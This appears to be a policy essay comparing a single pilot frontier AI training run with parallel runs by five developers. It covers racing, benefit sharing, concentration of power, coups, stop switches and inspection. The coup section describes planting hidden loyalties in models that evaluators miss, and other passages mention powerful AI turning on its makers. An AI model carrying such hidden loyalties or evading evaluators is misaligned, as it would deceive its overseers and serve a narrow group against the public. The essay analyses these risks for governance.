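If the states hand out copies of the cleared model, a pilot gives everyone outside the United States a 3C model sooner than a parallel step would. The larger Chinese company gains 180 days and the European company gains 780, while the American companies lose 120 and 70 days. Without copies, a pilot delays all five companies by 220 days, so the gaps between them don't change. The party with the most chips is therefore the most likely to want compensation for a pilot when copies are shared.

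It is hard to give countries an equal say in the run and also have them share its cost equally. If votes depend on investment, as in Forethought's plan, a poor country that cannot invest has almost no say. Giving every country one vote lets the countries that don't pay for the run outvote those that do.

Risk is different because no country can buy a smaller share of it. A model that escapes from Texas could do damage in Kenya, which has no developer in either design and perhaps no vote. With the invented probabilities used earlier, a pilot by a sixth body cuts the expected number of failed runs from 0.30 to 0.16. A country that shares the risk but trains no models therefore has good reason to prefer a pilot, whoever operates it.

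### What the first mover gains

The most obvious gain is a period of sole use of a stronger model. Suppose the larger American company operates the pilot and may use its model as soon as training ends on day 100. Nobody else has a 3C model until the smaller American company finishes on day 370, and the larger Chinese company finishes on day 620. The operator has sole use for 270 days and leads China by 520 days. In a parallel step, it would have sole use for 50 days and lead China by 300.

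Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers one way to value such a lead, using an economic model in which laboratories compete for a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one-third if all three are level. On the same scale, a 300-day lead multiplies the odds by about 2.1 and a 520-day lead by about 3.6. Gan chose the strength of this effect to make the model's laboratories race at an assumed speed, so the figures are only illustrative.

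The operator's staff would also keep what they learned at 3C, even with the weights locked away. And the operator can influence the safety standard, because evaluators would write their tests around the first model at the new level. If an American company were the operator and the clearance covered only its methods, a Chinese developer that came later could have to choose between adopting the American methods and asking for a separate ruling. Evaluators could write such a standard in good faith and still delay the operator's rivals by months.

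How much this matters depends on whether a lead lasts. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage. Gwern argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that a country with a lead of a year or two gains very little if it stands by while its rival catches up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes a similar point by noting that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

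But the United States chose not to use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb, and a government with a much stronger AI might choose differently. Its rivals cannot know in advance, so they will judge the advantage by what the first mover could do in 270 days. A promise of good behaviour will not reassure them much.

A pilot-run treaty can remove most of the gain from sole use by letting only evaluators use the model until followers have one too, though the model would otherwise sit idle. The gains in staff and standards from going first are smaller but harder to remove. Mixed teams would help, as would requiring evaluators to define the tests before anyone knows which developer will operate the pilot.

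### What would make following acceptable

MacAskill's note for Forethought describes the most specific offer to countries outside a joint project. A country is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not trained above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not attacked a member. In return, it can buy cheap but restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members promise to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

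Countries in good standing also share the reserved 10% of equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries with 7.4 billion people qualified, a country of 10 million would hold about 0.035% of the project and India about 1%. The nine founding members, with roughly 9% of the world's people, would hold 67% of the project. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible route to international control.

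China would give up a lot under these terms. A run at 3C in the example takes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, just above the limit, so a Chinese developer would have to stay at C to keep its country in good standing. China could buy a larger stake as a member, but it would still be following a project in which the United States holds a majority. The benefits are also easy to withdraw. The project could cut off access to the model within hours, and a pledge to respect sovereignty is only as reliable as the other side's reasons for keeping it. Chips or copies of the weights on a country's own territory would be harder to take back.

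The offer is also partly a threat. A country that signs to avoid exclusion from AI trade may not think the terms are fair. MacAskill expects other countries to have bargaining power too. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and a group of democracies could ban their citizens from working on American projects or threaten to start a rival one. That helps to explain why the plan makes the Netherlands a founder but not India, which has about eighty times as many people.

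Researchers call efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social gains "benefit sharing". In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues (2025) list three common motives: inclusive growth, technological self-determination for poorer countries, and geopolitical aims such as stronger partnerships on AI governance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes benefit sharing as an incentive for states to sign a treaty. It adds that leading states may favor benefit sharing because it could increase their share of the world market.

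Belfield separates the moral case for sharing AI's benefits from the case for a deal. The moral case is that everyone should benefit from so powerful a technology. The deal works like the protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which richer countries share benefits and get access to genetic resources or better biosafety in return. Misuse of AI in a poor country could harm rich ones, so they have reason to share benefits in exchange for its cooperation. But a deal favors countries that could cause more harm, and one with few chips and little capacity for misuse may have nothing to offer.

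Access to a model is also of limited use without the means to run it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) calls for more investment in local infrastructure, with financing and technical support, and reports that the UN Secretary-General has proposed a global fund for AI. A pilot run would give such a fund an obvious source of income, such as a fixed share of the cleared model's earnings. After a parallel step, the fund would have to collect from five developers and their governments.

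### States without a frontier developer

For most of the world, the choice between a pilot and a parallel step concerns developers in other countries. According to the figures from Abecassis and colleagues cited earlier, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. All other countries, which have more than 70% of the world's people, share the remaining 5%. The invented chip counts in the example are split similarly, with 76% American, 19% Chinese and 5% European.

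A common ceiling of 3C would apply to both Brazil and the United States, but Brazil has no developer that could reach it. The equal date would in effect mainly benefit two powers, with Europe a distant third. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that other countries have little leverage. Alexander calls their promised share of the benefits "a nice gesture" that the deal does not strictly need, since no other country can do much with AI.

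In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says he expects the United States and China to consult other countries from the start because important parts of the chip supply chain lie outside both, though he admits that his group left the distribution of power vague. He also thinks that a country such as Mongolia could ask, in return for hosting foreign data centres, to see what happens inside them or to own some of them. The host state of a pilot run could make the same demands, and would have a stronger case because its territory would be the most likely target of an attack.

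Dependence is the larger worry. Abecassis and colleagues warn that, besides cutting off access, countries with frontier models could build their own values into them or impose poor terms of trade. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that dependence would expose a country's economy, culture and politics to decisions made elsewhere. It advises middle powers to build enough capacity of their own to keep a choice, without trying to match the two leaders in everything. Neither design builds that capacity for them, but they could at least join a pilot run, since a consortium can sell shares or offer board seats to countries that could never train at 3C alone.

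China is also seeking these countries' support. In July 2026, it and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tech Policy Press describes as having a "Global South vision". If a treaty offered these countries nothing, some would probably give China diplomatic support against the treaty, or offer sites to a developer that wanted to avoid the treaty's limits.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how long a grievance of this kind can last. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members renounce the weapons. In exchange, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for this, and all five still have their weapons.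 India called the arrangement discriminatory, refused to sign and tested a device in 1974. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

Nearly every country has nonetheless joined the older treaty, and far fewer have built the bomb than many people feared in the 1960s. An unequal agreement can therefore last if most of its members gain from it. But a list of licensed developers drawn up on the day of a halt would work much like the 1967 cut-off, so it would need a way for newcomers to obtain a licence. A pilot run that ended only when the operator felt ready would, like the promise to disarm, have no deadline, and a fixed date for followers to start is worth more to them than a general commitment to equality.

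In both cases, the leading power restrains itself to get a deal, but Kokotajlo points out that a country's nuclear weapons are unlikely to turn on it, whereas he thinks powerful AI probably would under present conditions. If Washington and Beijing came to agree with him, being first at 3C would seem less of a privilege, and developers might demand payment to operate the pilot. As of late 2026, their behaviour suggests that they still see going first as an advantage.

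### Whether equal steps are unfair to the leader

Washington could object that a parallel step gives away an advantage that American companies earned. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that this creates a dilemma for Plan A. The plan attracts China by offering it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by technology. Inspections cannot solve this problem, because they only check compliance with terms that one side may not want.

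Kokotajlo agrees that shared research would be "a serious concession to China" and thinks it is one reason China might accept the deal. He replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, which the deal would lock in. If that is still too generous, negotiators could add or remove terms until both sides can accept the result.

The reply shows that the plan can be adjusted, but not that any version would satisfy both governments. If each cares only about its position relative to the other, any gain for one is a loss for the other, and bargaining cannot help. A deal becomes possible when both also want to avoid something worse, such as a war or a loss of control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) answers the charge of undue concession by arguing that American restraint benefits the United States, since a preventive war with a near-equal rival would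 be extremely damaging. Friedman grants that both countries could share such fears but doubts that fear alone would settle who keeps the lead.

Most of the objection concerns Plan A's open research, which a parallel step does not require. If developers keep their methods private, the larger American company in the example still has a 3C model 300 days before any Chinese company. The United States would give up the right to move earlier but keep the benefit of its chips, so China would remain behind despite gaining legal equality. An American government that wants to preserve its lead would prefer the parallel step to a pilot that shares its model on day 220, and China would prefer it to a pilot that an American company runs for its own use.

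The leader also loses some of its lead during the halt. The example assumed that all five developers were already at C, but in reality some would be below it and could close the gap while the leader waited. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a country that has stopped. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learned much of what it knew from the leader and has less and less left to copy. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months.

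Gan's result implies that an agreement between equals needs more monitoring, because the faster a country could catch up by cheating, the less time its rival has to respond. In the example with equal compute, deterring a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Terms fairer to China could therefore make a deal harder to keep, while Kokotajlo's locked-in American advantage in chips could make it more stable.

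The bargain also depends on how China sees its prospects. Plan A assumes that China will sign because it expects to lose the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this, putting the American lead at about eight months and noting that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much other manufacturing. A rising and confident country might not think it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to save itself. The Asia Society estimates an even smaller American lead of roughly two or three months, down from 12 to 14.

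One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the country falling behind usually wants one. That is sensible, but it means one side or the other will tend to be reluctant. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe their position will improve with time. He expects them to change their minds once they see that the American advantage in compute will last.

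Friedman doubts that better information would be enough. Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one open to foreign inspectors. A parallel step leaves China's AI industry in place. A pilot would require Beijing to let a foreign or shared project go first, so the pilot would probably need Chinese staff, a Chinese vote on stopping the run and a guaranteed date for Chinese developers to follow.

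### How the order of training affects racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to build a transformative AI first. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

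Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

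s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions that leave a 70% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 lowers that to 40%. With μ = 1, the average over all possible leads is as follows.

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams | 83% | 67% |
| Two teams | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually lowers the risk, as does anything that makes rivals mind losing less. But extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. The percentages depend on invented inputs, so they are not forecasts.

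The operator of a pilot run has no lawful competitor while it trains, so as long as it trusts the ban on other runs, it has nothing to gain by cutting corners to finish first. But developers might hurry to qualify as the operator, and on day 220 the five followers would start competing with each other much as they would have on the first day of a parallel step. Sharing the pilot's model with them would weaken their motive to race, since all five would already have a model as good as the one they would be training.

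In a parallel step, several developers compete from the start, but the ceiling limits what the winner gets. The winner can be the first to sell a 3C model but cannot go straight on to 10C. Losing such a race is much less serious than losing a race to superintelligence, so enmity in the model is lower. Small steps strengthen this effect and also reduce the advantage of going first in a pilot.

Gan's model of competing laboratories gives another reason for a binding common rule, because restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than the same rule for all of them. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the danger. With three laboratories, each would accept a month's delay only if the delay removed about 33 times as much hazard as a jointly managed industry would require. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with three racing laboratories,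 53% with two and 6% under a common limit on research. The 75% is an assumption taken from AI Futures, so the comparison between these figures matters more than their exact values.

Openness has different effects in the two models because they assume different kinds of openness. In the older model, by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how strong their rivals are but stay separate, and this knowledge usually increases the danger. In Gan's model, if laboratories publish every finding immediately, they share one frontier and slow to the coordinated pace because nobody can get ahead. In practice, laboratories would delay or omit some findings, so Plan A's open research would probably have some of both effects.

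There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but added to their risk of a setback. Among the 338 participants, those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. The clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one.

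The researchers had not planned this analysis, and neither of their planned hypotheses was supported. The effect of race position was also statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and governments may behave quite differently from paid participants. Still, the result suggests that followers may cut corners to recover lost time once they are free to train. The safety checks on followers should therefore be at least as strict as those on the pilot.

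Forethought says that merging the West's AGI projects might not produce the larger lead MacAskill hopes for, because China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights or trying to slow the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the merger by the need to beat China could also find it politically hard to pause. Forethought calls the overall effect unclear, but its best guess is that the merger would intensify racing between the two countries.

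A pilot conducted by the United States and its allies would provoke the same reactions, even if a treaty kept Chinese developers at C. China could prepare chips and better algorithms for when the treaty ended, or decide that it had more to gain by leaving. It would have less reason to do either if its inspectors could stop the pilot, the operator could not use the model, and Chinese companies had a date for starting their own runs.

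## Concentration of power

A model that always does what it is told can still be dangerous if only one group gives it orders. The group could use the model against rival developers, by automating research that they still do by hand, or against other states, for hacking or military planning. It could also use the model against its own public, for instance to sway elections or to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. The AI Futures Project describes the extreme case in Plan A. If a company managed to align superintelligence, "a tiny group of people, or possibly just a single individual" would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of the options these AIs presented would amount to taking over the world.

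Power today is unequal but much more spread out than that. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. How far a 3C model could change this depends on how much better it is than other models and how long one group has sole access to it.

### A three-month lead and a lasting one

A group with sole use of a 3C model would lead its rivals by roughly a year of progress at the early 2024 pace. That would be a large commercial advantage, but probably not enough to overpower a government.

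Concentration of power becomes a more serious problem if the model speeds up AI research. If the group's research goes s times as fast as everyone else's for a period T, the group gains (s − 1)T of progress on its rivals.

| Research speed | Gain from 90 days of sole use | Gain from five years of sole use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times normal | 18 days | 1 year |
| 2 times normal | 90 days | 5 years |
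| 5 times normal | 360 days | 20 years |

The formula is crude, since rivals can copy discoveries and faster research can compound. But it shows why a short pilot differs from a permanent monopoly, and why a big enough jump in capability makes them more alike. If only evaluators may use the pilot's model and everyone obeys the rules, T is zero and nobody gains anything.

If the host state breaks the treaty's terms, the length of exclusivity they set no longer matters, and holding followers back gives the host a larger lead. Suppose the United States seizes the pilot's site on day 100, as training ends. The larger Chinese company starts its own 3C run that day and needs 400 days to finish, so China has no equal model for 400 days. In a parallel step, the Chinese run would already have been under way for 100 days, and the American lead would be 300 days. If the seizure came on day 220, just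 before followers could start, the lead would again be 400 days, compared with 180 days in a parallel step.

### Forethought's case against a single project

Forethought compared one Western AGI project with several in December 2024 and updated the comparison in March 2025. It concluded that centralising would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power, but stressed how uncertain this was.

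A single project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses. Competing companies examine each other's products and try to show customers that their own serve society better. A project with no competitors would also have less reason to sell its best models widely and cheaply, so the public would have access to less capable AI, relative to the people inside the project, than it would under competition.

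A single project would probably also be closer to the American government. The president's attention is limited, so a single project would get more of it than each of several would. The project could then draw on the state's other resources, and neither the project nor the government would be much of a check on the other. Secrecy could make this worse. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

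As remedies, Forethought considers letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, and legally barring the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a powerful project could persuade the government to drop these safeguards. By contrast, a company facing real competitors has to sell good products to survive, whatever the government's policy is.

Some of this argument applies to an international pilot run. But unlike Forethought's single project, the pilot would still have competitors, because the five developers keep their staff and chips. Their engineers could recognise many abuses, though none of these engineers would have worked at 3C. The public would wait longer for a 3C model, but not indefinitely. In the earlier example, if the states shared the pilot's model, the public would wait 120 days longer than after a parallel step but would have five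 sellers from the start.

The objection that the operator is close to one government is weaker if no state has a majority on the board, but hardly changes if Washington controls it. The point about reversible policies applies in full, because the date on which followers may start is only a promise, which the operator could break. Followers with their own chips could then at least train without permission, whereas under a permanent monopoly like MAGIC, nobody else would have the chips or the experience to do so.

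### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have traditionally needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems could replace many of them. The paper describes three ways this could happen: leaders could openly replace staff with AIs loyal to them personally, someone could build hidden loyalties into AIs that others rely on, or a few people could have exclusive access to AIs that are unusually good at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design.

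A pilot run creates exclusive access by design, and the obvious response is to lock the model away. Hidden loyalties are harder to deal with. If the pilot's operator trained its model to favour one person's interests and the evaluators missed it, sharing the cleared model would put the same loyalty into all five developers' products. Sharing the model makes a pilot fairer to China and Europe, but it would also increase this risk. Five separately trained models are unlikely to have the same hidden loyalty, and each company could use its own model to test the others.

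Publishing the training methods would help in both designs. *total research transparency would be nice* argues that if outsiders could see how a company trained its AI systems, it would be much harder to plant a secret loyalty in the ones governments and armies may depend on.

For a centralised American project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts, empowered by an act of Congress to approve or block new training runs. Staff could object anonymously through a representative, and the project would prepare a plan for responding to an attempted power grab from within. These measures could stop a rogue manager or warn the outside world early. They would do less against a president with a majority in Congress, because Congress could repeal the board's powers. An international pilot would need a board whose authority did not come from the host state's laws.

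### Whether several states check one another

In the note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes putting a coalition of democracies in charge. Each member would fear losing power to the others and so insist on checks. MacAskill also argues that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

To illustrate the second argument, suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to rule as a dictator. If one of them runs a project, there is a 10% chance that it is run by a would-be dictator. The chance that at least five of the nine have this ambition is less than 0.1%.

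But this assumes equal votes. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States has 52%, so on ordinary decisions the median vote is always American and the risk goes back up to 10%. The argument works only for major decisions that need the founders' consent, so a pilot-run treaty would have to classify the admission of followers as a major decision.

MacAskill is also less confident about the alternative that matters most here, well-regulated private companies. An international project has the advantage over a purely American government project of constraining any single country, but MacAskill lists the concentration and abuse of power among its drawbacks compared with well-regulated private companies. A parallel step among licensed companies is much closer to the private-company alternative, so MacAskill's comparison favours the parallel step on concentration of power.

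### If the host state seizes the site

Three features of MacAskill's plan are relevant to a seizure of power: data centres spread across the founding states, stop switches for every founder, and weights split so that unlocking them takes two-thirds of the founders. The switches and split weights are meant to prevent the United States from taking full control after the project succeeds.

Spreading the data centres does little by itself in a pilot run. Suppose the project has 300,000 chips, half of them on American soil. The United States could seize those 150,000 and add the 500,000 that belong to the two American companies in the earlier example, giving it more than twice as many as the whole project had. The other founders could still use the sites abroad to run the 3C model if they could obtain the weights.

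A stop switch works better, especially if the chips shut down by default, as with the renewable licences described earlier, because soldiers could block a stop signal by cutting the cable. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version in which each of M countries regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only if at least N messages arrive. With eight foreign founders and N set at three, six of the eight would have to stop signing to shut the site down. MacAskill's version lets any founder shut it down alone, which protects better against a seizure but makes obstruction easier.

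Neither kind of switch protects the weights. If the host had already copied them, it could load them onto the American companies' chips, which might have no such switch. The licences that enforce the halt would therefore have to cover every large cluster in the host state, not just the pilot's. Even then, the host would have the hardware, good engineers and plenty of time to remove the locks.

Splitting the weights addresses this problem directly. Six of the nine founders must cooperate to unlock the model, so the United States would need five partners. If any six parts were enough, the other founders could also unlock the model without the United States and end its exclusive access. However, chips need the weights in usable form to train or run a model, so the split protects a stored model but not one in training or under evaluation, which is when a pilot's model is in use. MacAskill also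 includes the split only "if technically feasible".

Together, these measures would probably delay a determined host but not stop it. If removing the locks took 60 days, the 400-day lead would shrink to 340. The delay would matter more if other states used it to respond. MacAskill suggests that, besides withholding chip equipment, some countries might threaten cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres to stop the United States from building AGI alone. The same threats might deter a seizure, but a plan that relies on them is hardly peaceful.

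A government could also seize a model if all developers take the step at once. When the larger American company finishes its run on day 100, its model is already on American territory, perhaps with no foreign inspectors near the weights. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Defense Production Act might let the president take over enough computing resources to effectively ban other frontier training, though whether this is feasible is disputed. A government that took over its own company would gain a shorter lead than one that seized a pilot, but it would face fewer obstacles.

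Plan A tries to add checks on power by letting each side destroy the other's new data centres. The data centres could be in exposed locations abroad or, as Kokotajlo adds in the 80,000 Hours interview, have kill switches that the rival controls. An American leader who tried to use the country's AI to seize power would then risk losing most of the chips needed to run it. But a rival could also use this power for its own ends. Friedman warns that exposed sites could invite seizure, sabotage or a pre-emptive attack, and that a false alarm might cause them to be rapidly destroyed.

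### A cartel under a common ceiling

Five developers can check each other only if they remain independent. If the American and Chinese governments control who gets chips and licences, they can form a cartel with the developers they regulate and keep everyone else out. The governments could refuse licences to newcomers, hold the public ceiling at C while their own agencies used something better, or share the profits and give other countries only what they chose to.

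Plan A would create much of what is needed to concentrate power. In *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China tell chipmakers to supply only licensed customers, and other countries have little or no vote. The two countries' audits of each other would make it harder for the United States to cheat China, but would do little to protect a third country, such as Brazil, if both decided to cheat it.

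Plan A would also expose the public to government surveillance. It would ban further advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and let governments monitor activity in data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that if most of the economy runs on AI, this monitoring would let governments watch almost everything people do. The plan reserves some computing power for services that keep no record of a customer's requests. According to the critique, the worldwide limits would be the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips with this protection, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic form of it and 100 billion with none. If all three limits were reached, only about one chip in a million would offer the full protection.

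One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because under the plan more companies in more countries would have frontier AI and the public could see how it was trained and regulated. This would make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. The author added that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with much more private computing. In the interview, Kokotajlo compares the result to a food market where many equivalent products compete and each has a list of ingredients.

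Another participant suggested that companies unable to compete on capability would compete on privacy. European governments would want AI that could handle state secrets without their neighbours listening in, and ordinary customers might be able to use the same services. The critic doubted that foreigners would get access to those services, or that any of the three powers cared enough about privacy to offer it.

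A deeper objection, from a commenter, is that for every plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one in which the governments and companies carrying it out keep the power for themselves. If they are strong enough to impose the first plan, they can switch to the second. For example, China would have little reason to insist on privacy for the public if Washington was also happy to drop it.

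The plan's author accepted that AI tends to concentrate power, but argued that concentrating it in several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than concentrating it in one dictator. The author added that public research would make it harder for a president to use AI to take over a democracy.

The commenter is right about some safeguards but not all. A safeguard is likely to last if it protects one party to the deal from another, and much less likely if it protects people outside the deal. China would lose a great deal if the United States broke the common ceiling, so it has a strong reason to defend that rule, but neither government would lose much if both abandoned privacy protections. A consortium's split weights and stop switches likewise protect the founders from each other, but they don't protect anyone else if the founders agree.

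Public pressure could protect outsiders, but Plan A might weaken that pressure. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37. People who live on a state dividend can still vote, but they can't threaten to strike. Kokotajlo himself worries that governments have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer need.

Two governments could probably form a cartel more easily than nine, which favours a broad consortium. But the members of a consortium already belong to one organisation and make joint decisions about a single model. With five competing companies, the governments would have to organise the collusion themselves and make every company comply. If one company in one country refused, customers could switch to it.

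### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom proposes relying on ownership instead of a new international body. Under his proposal, called open global investment, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI. Individuals, pension funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

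The intended check is a double veto: the government could block a dangerous project or product, and the company would keep enough independence to avoid becoming an arm of the state. Influential people in many countries would own shares in the company, giving them a personal reason to oppose its seizure. Bostrom compares this to multinational companies that bring in prominent local families as investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts. Because the arrangement would use existing property laws, it could start sooner than a treaty organisation.

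Bostrom argues that this would be less unequal than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in such a project, its Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, where 0 means that everyone has the same share and 1 means that one person has everything. Bostrom puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is only slightly better, and this estimate covers ownership but not control.

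Control could be much more concentrated. In one example, Bostrom describes three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, the last perhaps going to founders and other key parties. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, the third class would have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too. But share classes like these would give founders an easy way to keep control if they wanted it.

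The model works whether a single company carries out the pilot run while its rivals wait or several companies train at the same time under a common ceiling. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or many would be better. Foreign shareholders would give a pilot's operator a reason to resist its own government, but not to let followers in, since each month of delay could raise the value of their shares. A treaty would still have to set the date for admitting followers.

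Property rights might also fail when they were needed most. Bostrom concedes that an AGI company could be more vulnerable to nationalisation than today's arms manufacturers, because it might make enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for mass unemployment. Offshore data centres and foreign-held keys would make seizure harder, but they have the same weaknesses here as in MacAskill's project.

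Wide share ownership could even strengthen a cartel. If politicians and wealthy investors in Washington, Beijing and Brussels all owned shares in the same few companies, they would have good reason to protect those companies from new competitors and from the public. Bostrom recognises the danger of public resentment and suggests that states, pension funds and perhaps a UN-controlled fund should own some of the shares. People without savings would then have an indirect stake, but they would have to trust whoever voted on their behalf.

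## What inspectors must verify under each design

Under either design, inspectors check that each declared run, which a developer reports in advance, stays within its permitted size. They also try to show that no covert run exists, meaning a hidden run that exceeds what the agreement allows. The work of checking declared runs grows with their number, but ruling out covert runs takes about the same work under both designs because a data centre is equally hard to hide.

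In the five-developer example, a parallel step gives inspectors five 3C runs to watch from the first day. By day 220, they have put in 910 days of inspection, counting each run's days separately. In the pilot design, they have watched one 3C run for 100 days by day 220, when the followers start. Once the last follower has finished, the totals are 2,250 days for the parallel step and 2,350 for the pilot. A pilot therefore mostly postpones the work, and reduces the total only if developers take copies of the cleared model instead of training their own.

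### The bright-line argument

While a pilot has sole permission, inspectors have a bright line, meaning a rule whose breach is obvious, because any other run above C is a violation, whatever its size or purpose. After a parallel step, five runs above C are lawful, so inspectors have to tell a permitted 3C run from a forbidden 4C run. Both use the same chips, staff and code, and on the same hardware the forbidden run lasts a third longer.

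Suppose inspectors can estimate the size of a run to within a fraction e either way. They can be sure of telling a permitted run of size a from a forbidden one of size b only if the highest estimate for the first is below the lowest estimate for the second:

a(1 + e) < b(1 − e), or e < (b − a)/(b + a).

Inspectors can tell 3C from 4C only if their error is below one-seventh, or about 14%. An error below 50% is enough to tell a lawful run at C from a rival's attempt to match the pilot at 3C. Inspectors might achieve that accuracy with little more than the number of chips, the electricity used and the length of the run.

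But developers may still train at C during the pilot, so inspectors still have a limit to measure. A company that trains at 1.33C exceeds its limit by the same proportion as a 4C run under a 3C ceiling, and catching it also requires a measurement error below 14%. The bright line helps inspectors catch a rival that tries to match the pilot, which is the more serious breach, but it does little about small overruns. Those still matter, because a third more compute is worth about five months of better methods at the 1.9-fold annual pace that Patel and Han estimated.

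The states could make the rule clearer by banning all large training runs during the pilot, including those at C. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the five companies' chips were serving customers. The companies would lose 220 days of training. Confirming how the chips were used would also be harder than it sounds, because much of reinforcement learning consists of a model producing attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers. In any case, this clear rule would end once followers were allowed to train at 3C.

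### The American plan of 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the US State Department published in March 1946, made the same argument about atomic energy. It considered a treaty under which each country would run its own atomic plants while international inspectors made sure that nobody built a bomb, and it concluded that inspection alone could not provide security. The same plants could make either fuel or explosives, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. Rival countries would keep distrusting each other's plants. Good scientists would not want careers as policemen, so the inspectors would tend to know less than the people they were inspecting.

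The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a warning, so nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The authority's own researchers would also know what to look for. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

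Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It added penalties that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and objected to losing its veto and to foreign control over its industry. The plan stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

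States eventually adopted an arrangement much like the one the 1946 report had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects plants that countries own and run. Its record at declared plants is fairly good, but it has missed hidden ones. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency visited regularly. In 1997, the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gives its inspectors wider access to undeclared sites in countries that sign it.

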